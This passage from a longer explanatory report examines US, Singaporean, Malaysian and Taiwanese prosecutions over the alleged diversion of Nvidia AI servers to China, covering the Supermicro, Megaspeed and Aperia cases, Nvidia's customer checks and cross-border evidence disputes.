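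Sun initially pleaded not guilty. He pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, as part of a deal with prosecutors (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The plea became public the next day, when the court unsealed documents (MLex, *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US to role in AI server diversion*).

He admitted four conspiracies:

- to violate US export controls
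- to smuggle goods from the United States
- to defraud the United States
- to obstruct justice

The March indictment contained only the first three counts, so prosecutors must have added the obstruction count later. The public reports do not describe the conduct it covers. It may relate to the December inspection, or to something Sun did once he knew about the investigation.

The court plans to sentence Sun in September 2027, after the expected date of Liaw's trial. Courts often wait like this so that the judge can consider a defendant's cooperation.

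Sun's plea is the strongest confirmation so far that a conspiracy existed, because he admitted his part in it to a court. A conspiracy needs at least two people, but the other person could have been the broker from the warehouse or someone at Company-1 rather than Liaw. The plea also doesn't establish that all $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China.

Prosecutors generally cannot use one defendant's guilty plea as proof that another is guilty. They would have to call Sun as a witness and let Liaw's lawyers question him. Sun could probably explain who ordered the dummy servers and whom he kept informed. The defence would point out that Sun faces up to 30 years in prison on the first three counts alone, so he has a strong reason to please the government. Messages that support his account would therefore be important. Sun's lawyer declined to comment on the plea.

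### Liaw's defence and Chang's absence

Liaw denies the charges, but his lawyers have said little publicly about how they will answer the evidence. At a hearing in June 2026, his lawyer revealed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena for documents about Liaw and others in the indictment, and argued that the documents could be material to the defence. The court then moved the trial from November 2026 to March 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). Some reports give an unconfirmed date of May 2027.

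The subpoena also suggests that the investigation was still open. Prosecutors are not supposed to use a grand jury mainly to gather evidence for charges they have already brought. They can use one to look for new charges or new defendants, and they did add an obstruction count against Sun.

The Justice Department described Chang as a fugitive when it announced the charges. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that he had pleaded not guilty. But Constantin reported in October that Chang had not appeared in court, which a defendant in a serious federal case normally has to do to enter a plea, so Bloomberg's report may have been mistaken. If Chang is in Taiwan, American prosecutors may struggle to bring him to trial, since the United States and Taiwan have no extradition treaty.

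Chang's absence could help or hurt Liaw. Prosecutors accuse Chang of much of the interference with the audits, including the false leases, and Liaw could try to blame him without Chang there to dispute it. But Liaw can't call Chang to testify that Liaw knew nothing.

### Supermicro's response

Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, as the company noted on the day of the arrests in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). It cut ties with all three defendants, and Liaw left the board. Charles Liang, the chief executive and another co-founder, wrote to investors that the company was a victim.

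The charges partly support him. Prosecutors say that the defendants deceived Supermicro's compliance team, which would have been unnecessary if the whole company had been involved in the scheme. But Supermicro received the revenue from Company-1's orders. Under US law, a company can be criminally liable for what its employees do as part of their jobs if they act at least partly for its benefit. Supermicro therefore has an interest in presenting the defendants as having acted against it.

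In April 2026, the company's independent directors opened an investigation. They hired the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson, which brought in the consultancy AlixPartners to examine the accounts. Supermicro (2026) announced the results on August 20. The investigators found no evidence that any current member of senior management knew of the alleged scheme or of any actual diversion, and they found that compliance staff had acted in good faith.

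These findings leave some gaps. The finding on "current" management does not cover Liaw, who had left. The investigators did not find that Supermicro had "directly" sold controlled products to buyers or places it knew were prohibited, but prosecutors allege indirect sales through Company-1. The review covered the transactions in the indictment and a selection of other customers, not every sale of restricted products. Supermicro has not published the full findings, so outsiders can't judge how thorough the review was.

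The finding of good faith also seems hard to reconcile with the alleged "friendly" auditor, though he may have come from outside the compliance team or may not have realised that Chang was using him. Supermicro dismissed or disciplined several employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company policies or its code of conduct, but did not say whether their conduct involved Company-1. In May, before the investigation ended, Liang told investors that nobody at the company was involved apart from the people in the indictment.

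An earlier internal investigation, which followed the resignation of Supermicro's auditor, EY, in 2024, had also cleared the company. It included a review of 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at Supermicro had tried to get around export controls or knew of any diversion. According to prosecutors, the scheme was already under way by then. The review may not have included any sales to Company-1, but the episode is a reason for caution about conclusions drawn from a selection of transactions.

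Supermicro says it has adopted all of the directors' recommendations for improving its export compliance and is still cooperating with the authorities. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, has separately demanded documents about Supermicro's customers, including Company-1.

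## Megaspeed and the December 2026 charges

On December 8, 2026, prosecutors in New York added a defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, to the Supermicro case. They allege that he ordered servers on behalf of Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, and helped send them to China. Megaspeed had already bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware under its own name, and Nvidia, US officials and the Singaporean police had looked into the company. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing.

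### What Megaspeed does

Megaspeed installs Nvidia GPUs in data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia and sells computing power to other companies. Before November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent this computing power legally as long as the chips stayed outside China.

Megaspeed began as part of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, which spun it off about five months after the first chip rule, according to Thairath Online. 7Road sold it to Huang Le Ltd., a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang Le, a Chinese businesswoman also known as Alice Huang. She ran Megaspeed until August 2025.

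If a Chinese company still controlled Megaspeed after the sale, shipments to Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres could have broken the 2023 rule on Chinese-owned companies abroad, even if no chips went to China.

In June 2024, Megaspeed was about to buy $2 billion worth of Nvidia products, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. By November 2025, it had imported at least $4.6 billion worth, or around 136,000 chips, Thairath Online reported from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data. More than half of the chips were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. The average price was about $34,000 per chip, close to the price in the Earthmade order.

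Megaspeed made most of its purchases within six weeks in spring 2025, according to Crypto News Navigator. The approaching AI Diffusion Rule could explain the hurry.

Reuters reviewed internal company records covering a much larger sum, $13.3 billion in 2024 and 2025 (*Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals*, The Straits Times, 2026). The total includes deposits, loans and about $300 million in agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries, so it doesn't show that Megaspeed bought three times as many chips as it imported.

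The records include $3.6 billion in deposits from Apex Enterprise Solutions, a unit of Alibaba in Singapore, according to *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Apex made agreements for computing capacity through 2028 and for Blackwell-based systems. Renting capacity was probably lawful. The legality of the agreements for systems is less clear, because a customer that controls the machines might be able to move them. Alibaba's denial in the Supermicro case covered Supermicro, the Thai company OBON and the brokers, so it doesn't conflict with these records.

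Stanciuc also described an $804 million order for GB300 systems, which combine Nvidia's B300 GPUs with its CPUs. The supplier had links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States has sanctioned for aiding the Chinese military.

### The charges against Shao

Shao, 52, is a Chinese citizen who heads an unnamed Chinese electronics company, according to CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026). The superseding indictment charges him with the same three conspiracies as the original. Scribner (2026) reported in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* that prosecutors say Shao financed purchases of Nvidia servers for Megaspeed and helped coordinate their shipment to China. He allegedly placed the orders through companies he controlled, to hide that they were for Megaspeed and customers in China.

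The other two defendants are Yih-Shyan Liaw, who is awaiting trial, and Ruei-Tsang Chang. Shao and Chang are fugitives, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026).

The servers in the case were worth about $2.5 billion and reportedly contained H200s and B200s, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Charges Three Men Over Alleged $2.5 Billion Nvidia Server Diversion*. Company-1, the Southeast Asian buyer in the March indictment, bought servers of the same value from Supermicro. Shao's orders are therefore probably part of the trade that prosecutors had already described, so the $2.5 billion shouldn't be counted twice.

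Neither Scribner nor the Reuters report, *US charges person working on behalf of Megaspeed with diverting Nvidia technology* (2026), gives Megaspeed's share of that total or the dates of Shao's orders. Neither quotes any messages or payment records, so it is hard to judge the strength of the evidence against him.

If Shao did finance the purchases through his own companies, a seller or bank checking the payments might never have seen Megaspeed's name. In the ALX case, payments from China helped investigators because they didn't match the declared customers. Here, investigators would have needed to find out who Shao was acting for, probably from messages, contracts or a witness.

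Prosecutors have said little publicly about the final customers. Jamie McDonald, the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, said that some of Megaspeed's customers had "ties to the Chinese military". Scribner reported that one was a conglomerate with such ties but did not name it. Alibaba and the Inspur-linked supplier appear in Megaspeed's records, but that isn't evidence that either is connected to the conglomerate.

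Alice Huang is not a defendant either. Still, the Associated Press called the indictment the Trump administration's "most definitive allegation to date" that Megaspeed had facilitated smuggling, in a story that Broadband Breakfast ran as *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026). Prosecutors may not yet have enough evidence of what Megaspeed's managers knew, or they may be planning further charges.

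Megaspeed responded on November 15, about three weeks before the new charges. According to 黃 (2026), in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*, the company had hired outside lawyers to investigate, denied breaking any law, and stressed that Alice Huang had left on August 30, 2025. Her departure does little to answer the allegations, because the $510 million in shipments that prosecutors highlighted in March took place before she left.

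Shao may never face trial, especially if he is in China, which does not extradite its own citizens. Prosecutors could still present evidence about him at Liaw's trial because they accuse both men of joining the same conspiracy.

### Nvidia's checks

Nvidia reviewed Megaspeed as a prospective customer in 2023. At the time, Megaspeed had no reported revenue, and an apparent shell company had taken it over days earlier. Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, told two House committees under oath that the review "did not find any red flags", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026).

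The company's lack of revenue and recent change of owner should together have prompted more questions, even though new companies often have no revenue. Its previous parent was Chinese, which was particularly relevant because the 2023 rule was approaching.

Nvidia later visited Megaspeed's data centres. It said its due diligence had found no illegal diversion, according to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. But Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw on its visits, according to Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. Even a gap of 20,000 chips would be worth nearly $700 million and make up about 15% of the 136,000 imported.

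Teter also indicated that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026). That tolerance is defensible for a customer with more than 100,000 chips, since equipment breaks or moves between sites, but those causes would not explain a gap in the tens of thousands.

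Nvidia eventually stopped selling to Megaspeed, but accounts conflict on when and why. The Commerce and Justice departments date the block to June 2025. According to *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026), Teter could not recall a June block and said he ordered one in October, after an Nvidia team failed to complete a physical check at a Malaysian site. Nvidia may have made two separate decisions to stop sales.

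The Straits Times reported that Megaspeed had refused Nvidia access. Evans, who cites individual pages of the transcript, reported that the Nvidia team was told Malaysian authorities were carrying out their own inspection and wanted the equipment left in place. A refusal by Megaspeed would be much more suspicious than a request from the authorities, but it isn't clear who gave the team this explanation.

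Either way, Megaspeed may still have been able to buy Nvidia hardware from server makers, through which Nvidia sells many of its chips. Teter indicated that Nvidia might not have told these companies it had cut Megaspeed off. Teter also testified that Nvidia did not tell the US government.

Nvidia had little information about where its chips were between visits. Teter said the chips have no "inherent tracking mechanism" and compared them to laptops and cars whose makers don't know where their products end up. Asked whether he knew of Megaspeed diverting chips to China, he replied, "I don't think I know that even today."

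The independence of Nvidia's checks is also in question because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang. The Justice Department has said it has no evidence that he broke the law. But in 2025, he and two other senior Nvidia executives met her and a Megaspeed lawyer to discuss the Singaporean investigation. Teter understood that the executives wanted him to find out what was happening, so he contacted BIS investigators. They told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an ongoing investigation.

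When House investigators asked whether Jensen Huang had wanted this done as a favour to her, Teter said one "must consider the possibility". He had no direct proof, and a company might reasonably want to know why the police were investigating a major customer. But a seller has a financial reason to believe its customers, and staff may find it even harder to challenge one who is close to the chief executive.

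The two men also disagree about when Jensen Huang, the chief executive, learned of the sales block. Teter said he told Huang "right away" and that Huang accepted it, while Huang said he learned of it "quite a bit later", according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026). If Teter is right, the relationship did not stop Nvidia from blocking sales to Megaspeed, but it could still have delayed the decision or made earlier checks less demanding.

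### The US and Singaporean inquiries

The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024, after its own monitoring found signs that someone might be transshipping chips. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month, BIS and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and questioned Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The two departments gave this account in a joint statement in November 2026, according to 黃.

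*美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導* (吳, 2026) explained that the Commerce and Justice departments were responding partly to reports that Commerce had halted its work because of Teter's call in August 2025. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributed the pause to the Justice Department. The accounts could all be partly true, since prosecutors often ask other agencies to step back from a criminal case, and Teter's call may have given Commerce another reason to pause. The December charges show at least that the wider investigation had not ended.

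The New York Times reported that US officials also found Nvidia products that Megaspeed had ordered still in boxes at Sedenak Tech Park in Malaysia. The data centre may not have been ready, which would help explain why Nvidia saw fewer chips than Megaspeed had imported, or the boxes may have been meant for shipment elsewhere. Unopened boxes are also weak evidence of what was inside, given the alleged use of dummy servers in the Supermicro case.

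The Singaporean police, by contrast, told CNBC in October 2025 that they were investigating "suspected breaches of our domestic laws", according to Cryptorank's *Nvidia client Megaspeed investigated in Singapore for export violations*. They could therefore find that Megaspeed had deceived a supplier without deciding whether anyone had violated US export controls. Alice Huang came under investigation because she was one of Megaspeed's key controllers at the time, according to a Ministry of Home Affairs explanation in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026).

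Crypto News Navigator reported that the police detained her for questioning and restricted her travel, which Nvidia had no power to do. However, Megaspeed's known data centres were in Malaysia and Indonesia, outside the police's jurisdiction. Officers could obtain contracts, bank records and messages by searching in Singapore, but they would need help from those countries' governments to count the chips.

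### Whether the findings conflict

The public figures for Megaspeed cover different things:

| Figure | What it covers | Declared location of the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| About 136,000 chips, worth at least $4.6 billion | Megaspeed's imports from 2023 to November 2025 | Malaysia and Indonesia |
| Tens of thousands fewer chips | What Nvidia saw on its visits | Megaspeed's data centres |
| $13.3 billion | Contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions in 2024 and 2025 | Not all of it is hardware |
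| About $2.5 billion | Servers in the New York case, for Megaspeed and others | Company-1 in Southeast Asia |

The new charges probably concern mostly different servers from the ones Nvidia checked on its visits. If Bloomberg is right that Company-1 was OBON in Bangkok, its servers went through Thailand and would not have appeared in Malaysian or Indonesian customs data. Nvidia would have had no reason to look for them in Megaspeed's data centres, because the orders were allegedly in other companies' names. Its inspectors could have found every chip they expected there even if Shao was sending other servers to China.

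This would also explain why Megaspeed might have used a front company. Megaspeed could buy servers openly for Malaysia, so it had less need to hide orders unless the servers were going somewhere else.

The import data and Nvidia's count are harder to reconcile, because both concern Megaspeed's own hardware in Malaysia and Indonesia. Some chips may have arrived after the visits, stayed in boxes, gone to sites that Nvidia did not see, or been sent to China. To find out, investigators would need to check serial numbers from Nvidia's sales records against the machines at every site on roughly the same date. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

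Crypto News Navigator also reported that investigators had found a Chinese company that used Megaspeed's branding and advertised jobs near Shanghai working on restricted Nvidia GPUs. This is a useful lead but weak evidence of smuggling, because engineers in Shanghai can operate servers in Malaysia remotely. A delivery record or a serial number from a machine in China would be much stronger evidence.

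## The Singapore fraud case

Singapore's prosecutors have charged five people and six companies over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia GPUs. The prosecutors accuse the main defendants of lying to the manufacturers Dell, Supermicro and Asus about who would use the machines. They have not charged anyone with exporting chips to China, and they can win without showing that any chips arrived there. No court has yet reached a verdict.

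The investigation began with an anonymous tip. On February 26, 2025, the police and Singapore Customs raided 22 locations, seized documents and electronic records, and arrested nine people, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). The next day prosecutors charged three men. The Star's *Three men charged with fraud in Singapore case* (2025) named them as Alan Wei Zhaolun and Aaron Woon Guo Jie, both Singaporeans, and Li Ming, a Chinese national.

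K Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, denied on March 3 that Washington was behind the raids. He said the tip had not come from any government and the United States had made no request, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025). Many people had assumed US involvement because of the timing. A month before the raids, the Chinese company DeepSeek had launched an AI assistant that alarmed American investors, and US officials were looking into whether it had bought restricted chips through Singapore. The publicity around DeepSeek may still have prompted the person who sent the tip, whom the authorities have not identified.

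### Fraud in place of an export offence

Singapore "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Breaking the US chip rule is therefore not in itself a crime there. But server makers have to follow that rule, so they ask buyers who the end user will be. A buyer who lies may be committing fraud under Singapore law.

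The main charge comes from section 424B of the Penal Code, which covers fraud by false representation. Combining the text in Lawplayer's *Penal Code 1871 s 424B* with the definitions in the eGazette's *Penal Code 1871*, prosecutors have to prove four things:

1. The defendant made a representation, for example that his company would be the end user.
2. It was untrue or misleading.
3. He knew that it was, or might be, untrue or misleading.
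4. He acted fraudulently or dishonestly.

Where the charge is conspiracy, they also have to prove an agreement to do this.

A "representation" can be about the speaker's own state of mind. A buyer who promises to use the servers himself may later change his plans, but if he already intends to resell them when he makes the promise, he is misstating his intention. The offence is then complete before the servers leave the factory, regardless of whether they end up in Shenzhen or in a warehouse in Singapore.

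Prosecutors don't have to show that the lie worked either. Under the older offence of cheating, the deception must have caused the victim to hand over property or do something harmful. *Amendments to Penal Code introduced by Criminal Law Reform Act*, by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, explains that the new offence has no such requirement, and the false statement need not be material. So Dell's staff would not have to testify that they would have refused the order if they had known the truth.

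The maximum sentence under Section 424B is 20 years, the same as for a wilful export violation in the United States and twice the maximum for cheating someone into delivering property. The section took effect on July 28, 2023, and the first alleged lies date from November 2023, when the second US chip rule took effect. If the orders had come six months earlier, prosecutors would probably have had to rely on the cheating offence.

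The fourth element, dishonesty, may be the hardest to prove. The suppliers presumably received full payment, so the defence could argue that nobody lost anything. Section 424B does not mention a loss, but prosecutors must still persuade a judge that the false answers were dishonest rather than careless.

Shanmugam said companies may also have misstated the servers' final destination in customs documents, which would mean they had defrauded Singapore's own agencies. Customs was investigating possible offences under two trade laws. To prove this, investigators would need to know where the servers were really going, and much of that evidence is abroad. The authorities do not appear to have announced any customs charges since.

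### The two groups of buyers

Wei, Woon and Jenny Lim ran three related companies known as the Aperia Group. Wei was chief executive, Woon was head of sales and Lim was chief financial officer. Li had no announced role at Aperia. He allegedly controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life, whose name, like that of Janford Realtor in the Tampa case, did not suggest a buyer of servers.

In March 2025 prosecutors valued the transactions at $390 million, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions*. They attributed about $250 million of this to Wei and Woon, according to Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips*. The remaining $140 million was presumably Li's. Wei's lawyer at the time, Shashi Nathan, said he wanted to see proof of the value of his client's transactions.

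Investigators had seized 42 phones and computers by then and were asking banks for statements, a prosecutor told the court, according to Singapore Law Watch's *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers*. Over the defence's objections, the judge accepted bail amounts between S$600,000 and S$1 million. (A Singapore dollar was worth about 78 US cents in late 2026.)

The first charge sheets accused the men of falsely promising suppliers that they would pass the servers only to the authorised recipients, ThePrint reported. On April 2, 2026, prosecutors charged Lim with conspiring with Wei and Woon to tell Dell's Singapore branch that Aperia International would be the end user, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026). In July they widened the alleged conspiracy to eight counts involving Dell, Supermicro and Asus,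 and to all three Aperia companies. The counts cover November 2023 to February 2025, the month of the raids.

The account of Li's alleged lies has changed more. Prosecutors first accused him of presenting Luxuriate Your Life as the end user. In the July 2026 version, they allege that he told Supermicro twice in November 2023 that the company would hold the servers and lease them to others, and that he was its employee. Prosecutors now have to disprove the leasing claim, which may be harder than showing that the company had no use for the servers itself. They could do so with evidence that the company sold the servers outright or never had anywhere to run them.

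Li also faces three charges that don't concern suppliers. One is for knowingly taking part in running Luxuriate Your Life for a fraudulent purpose. The other two are for helping someone gain unauthorized access to another company's bank account, and for helping a director of another company neglect his duties. The police have not explained how the bank account or the director was connected to the servers, although borrowed accounts and inattentive directors are common in front companies.

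### The house and the S$56 million

The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), dated July 1, put the assets "seized or prohibited" at more than S$56 million. Almost all of that is one house, worth about S$55 million. The police had issued an order prohibiting its sale but had not seized it. They had seized only about S$1 million, from bank accounts.

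On July 6, prosecutors charged Wei with three counts of money laundering. One count concerns the house in Chee Hoon Avenue. *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026) reported that he allegedly bought it between July and October 2024, partly with S$38 million in criminal proceeds. The other two counts concern about S$5.8 million in his bank accounts, of which prosecutors say S$3.2 million came from crime. Woon and Lim each face one count over S$1.2 million, of which about S$1 million allegedly came from crime.

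Prosecutors told the court in 2025 that Wei had paid himself tens of millions in dividends and that Woon had received a bonus in the millions. The charge over the house is consistent with the claim about Wei's dividends, but the charge against Woon covers rather less than the bonus prosecutors described.

If the sums in the charges don't overlap, the three executives made about S$43 million, or roughly 13% of the $250 million in transactions. That would be a very high margin for reselling servers, and could mean that customers paid extra for a buyer whose name suppliers would accept. But GPUs were scarce in 2024, so honest resellers could also charge a premium. The proceeds and the $250 million also may not cover exactly the same sales.

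All the money laundering charges depend on the fraud. If a court decides that nobody lied to the suppliers, the profits from those sales were not criminal proceeds.

### The 917 servers

Prosecutors brought the newest charges on November 13, 2026, against Shi Bingzhe and two companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial. The companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026). Shi was Superphi's director and NJ Global's chief operating officer.

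Shi's 41 charges are for allegedly consenting to money laundering by the two companies, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026), though some news reports gave the impression that he had been involved in the fraud itself. The police treat the servers as the proceeds of fraud. Aperia International allegedly obtained them by fraud, so a company that took them with reasonable grounds to believe that would be laundering.

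The police have not published messages or documents that show what Shi knew. He could argue that he was an ordinary customer of a real technology company and did not know what it had told Dell.

These sales could also strengthen the case against Aperia. If Aperia International passed 917 servers to two other companies, it was not the servers' end user, and the invoices and bank records that would prove this are probably in Singapore. Aperia could reply that it had meant to keep the servers and changed its mind, but 41 transactions in ten months would make that defense difficult to sustain.

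At the price in the Earthmade order, about $280,000 each, 917 servers would cost roughly $258 million, close to the $250 million that prosecutors attributed to Wei and Woon in 2025. This suggests that the two figures largely cover the same servers, and that the servers held expensive AI chips, since ordinary servers cost far less. If each server held eight GPUs, there would be about 7,300 GPUs in total. These estimates are rough because neither the police nor prosecutors have published prices or models.

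The charges announced so far, with Singapore-dollar amounts for the alleged criminal proceeds only, are:

| Defendant | Charged | Charges | Amount alleged | Public answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei | Feb 27 and Mar 6, 2025; July 6, 2026 | 8 fraud, 3 money laundering | S$38 million for the house; S$3.2 million in accounts | Contests all charges |
| Aaron Woon | Feb 27 and Mar 6, 2025; July 1, 2026 | 8 fraud, 1 money laundering | About S$1 million | None found |
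| Li Ming | Feb 27, 2025; July 1, 2026 | 2 fraud, 1 fraudulent trading, 2 others | None published | Lawyer declined to comment |
| Jenny Lim | Apr 2 and July 1, 2026 | 8 fraud, 1 money laundering | About S$1 million | None found |
| Luxuriate Your Life | July 1, 2026 | 2 fraud | None published | None found |
| Aperia International | July 6, 2026 | 5 fraud | None published | Contests all charges |
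| Aperia Cloud Services (II) | July 6, 2026 | 2 fraud | None published | Contests all charges |
| A-Speed Infotech | July 6, 2026 | 1 fraud | None published | Contests the charge |
| Shi Bingzhe | Nov 13, 2026 | 41 money laundering | 917 servers | None found |
| NJ Global Financial | Nov 13, 2026 | 35 money laundering | Part of the 917 | None found |
| Superphi | Nov 13, 2026 | 6 money laundering | Part of the 917 | None found |

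The police announced the charges against the first four companies together on July 1, but the three Aperia companies were not due in court until July 6.

### The defence

Wei and the Aperia companies have given the most detailed response to the charges. Their lawyers at WongPartnership said their clients would contest every charge and were cooperating with the authorities so that "the regulatory flux is taken into consideration", Alkhatib reported. The lawyers added that the transactions involved suppliers and customers in the United States and elsewhere, and had to comply with several countries' rules.

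Confusion over changing US rules would be a better defence to an export charge than to a fraud charge, because a false statement about who will use a server is false whatever the rules are. It could still help the defendants argue that they were not dishonest. A cloud company might, for instance, think of itself as the end user of machines that it owns and rents out, and the supplier's form might not have made the meaning of "end user" clear. That explanation would be less convincing if Aperia sold the machines.

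Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia, Dell, Supermicro or Asus of wrongdoing, according to The Edge Singapore. The fraud charges allege that the defendants deceived the server makers Dell, Supermicro and Asus.

### Contents and final destination

In March 2025 Shanmugam said that Dell and Supermicro had supplied servers to companies based in Singapore, and that the servers had then gone to Malaysia. He said "we do not know for certain at this point" whether they had stayed there. He would not guess whether any had reached China or DeepSeek, and he had no figure for the number of servers.

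The minister said only that the authorities had "assessed" that the servers might contain Nvidia chips and other items under US control. More than a year later, Chua (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, still described the servers as "possibly embedded" with Nvidia AI chips. She reported that the authorities thought the servers "most likely" contained controlled items, which is firmer than the minister's wording.

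The police may know more than they have published. A server's model number on an invoice often reveals which GPUs it holds, and investigators have had the companies' records since the raids. But the fraud charges concern alleged lies to the suppliers, so they don't depend on the server model. A judge might treat those lies less seriously if China could lawfully buy all the chips in the servers.

The authorities have reported less progress in establishing where the servers ended up. In November 2026 the Ministry of Home Affairs said that the servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the local market, and that the police had been investigating whether they then went elsewhere. Shanmugam had publicly said much the same 20 months earlier.

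Nvidia's sales figures don't show how many chips passed through Singapore on the way to Malaysia, because most of the billings attributed to Singapore were to companies that had the hardware sent elsewhere. Tan (2026) reported in *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* that Nvidia's accounts attributed 22% of one quarter's billings to Singapore. But a Singaporean minister told Parliament that products physically delivered there made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue.

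### What Singapore asked for

"We have no visibility beyond our borders," Shanmugam said at the March 2025 press conference. Singapore had asked the United States for information because the suppliers were American, and Malaysia because the servers had gone there. Shanmugam said Singapore needed evidence from both countries to investigate and possibly prosecute. Malaysia's trade ministry opened its own inquiry, according to The Vibes' *Malaysia, US, Singapore to address trade involving US-sanctioned chips* (2025).

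The later requests to the United States centred on Supermicro. The police wanted information from the company, which "provided limited cooperation", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs. At a meeting on July 7, 2025, the police and the Attorney-General's Chambers asked US authorities to help secure its cooperation. From September 2025, the police repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI. On November 12, 2026, the ministry said that Singapore had still received only "limited information or assistance" about the company.

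The ministry did not specify which records it wanted or whether it had made formal legal requests, which foreign authorities usually need to compel a company to hand over records. It made the complaint in a statement mainly about Megaspeed, so the missing records may matter less to the Aperia charges. Police had let Megaspeed's former managing director leave Singapore with a warning in February 2026.

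Supermicro's sales staff would know exactly what a buyer had told them about the end user, and the company's serial numbers could identify a server that later turned up in China. Police can probably recover the buyers' side of the correspondence from the 42 seized devices. They may also find it easier to get evidence from Dell than from Supermicro, since Lim and the others allegedly lied to Dell's Singapore branch, whose staff and files are within reach of the local courts.

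Supermicro disputes the criticism. *Singapore Authorities Contradict Super Micro's (NASDAQ: SMCI) Cooperation Claims* (Prior, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that the company had "fully cooperated" with US and Taiwanese officials and was "engaging with all requests from Singapore authorities to date". The second phrase is weaker, because a company can engage with every request and still hand over very little, so both accounts may be accurate.

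American officials have not really answered. Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* that the Justice Department referred The Straits Times to its announcement of the charges against Supermicro's co-founder, the State Department had nothing to add and the FBI did not reply. Five days after Singapore's complaint, the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) mentioned the joint check at Megaspeed in June 2025 but not the requests that began two weeks later. Prosecutors in New York may have been reluctant to share evidence about Supermicro while building their own case against Liaw. This is a guess, but it would explain why the two governments had such difficulty exchanging records even though they could inspect a company together.

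Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital development minister, later discussed the dispute with the US deputy secretary of state during a visit to Washington on November 12 and 13. She said afterwards that the two countries had agreed to keep communicating about the investigations, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026). Neither government disclosed whether Singapore would get the information about Supermicro.

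## Investigations in Malaysia and Taiwan

Singapore's police traced the servers in their fraud case to Malaysia, where they had no power to search for them. Malaysia's trade ministry opened an inquiry in 2025. The ministry does not appear to have published any findings about whether the servers were at their declared sites or had left the country, and no charges over them appear to be public in Malaysia.

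Taiwan's investigation has produced far more public detail. Prosecutors in the port city of Keelung have charged nine people and described the routes by which 74 Nvidia B300 servers allegedly reached China.

### Why Malaysia may have had no case

Malaysian officials do not seem to have explained the lack of charges, but the timing may account for it. Singapore's police raided the alleged sellers in February 2025, and Malaysia did not announce its permit rule for American AI chips until that July. If a Malaysian company had sent the servers on to China before then, investigators might have found the data centre empty but had no crime to charge.

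In the Earthmade case in Los Angeles, a member of the alleged scheme emailed a Malaysian official in March 2024 to say that 27 servers had gone to a buyer based in China. No Malaysian prosecution seems to have followed.

Malaysia already had other laws it could use, such as the one against lying to customs. But the lies in the Singapore case were allegedly told to server makers, mostly by people in Singapore, and the servers may have entered Malaysia with accurate papers.

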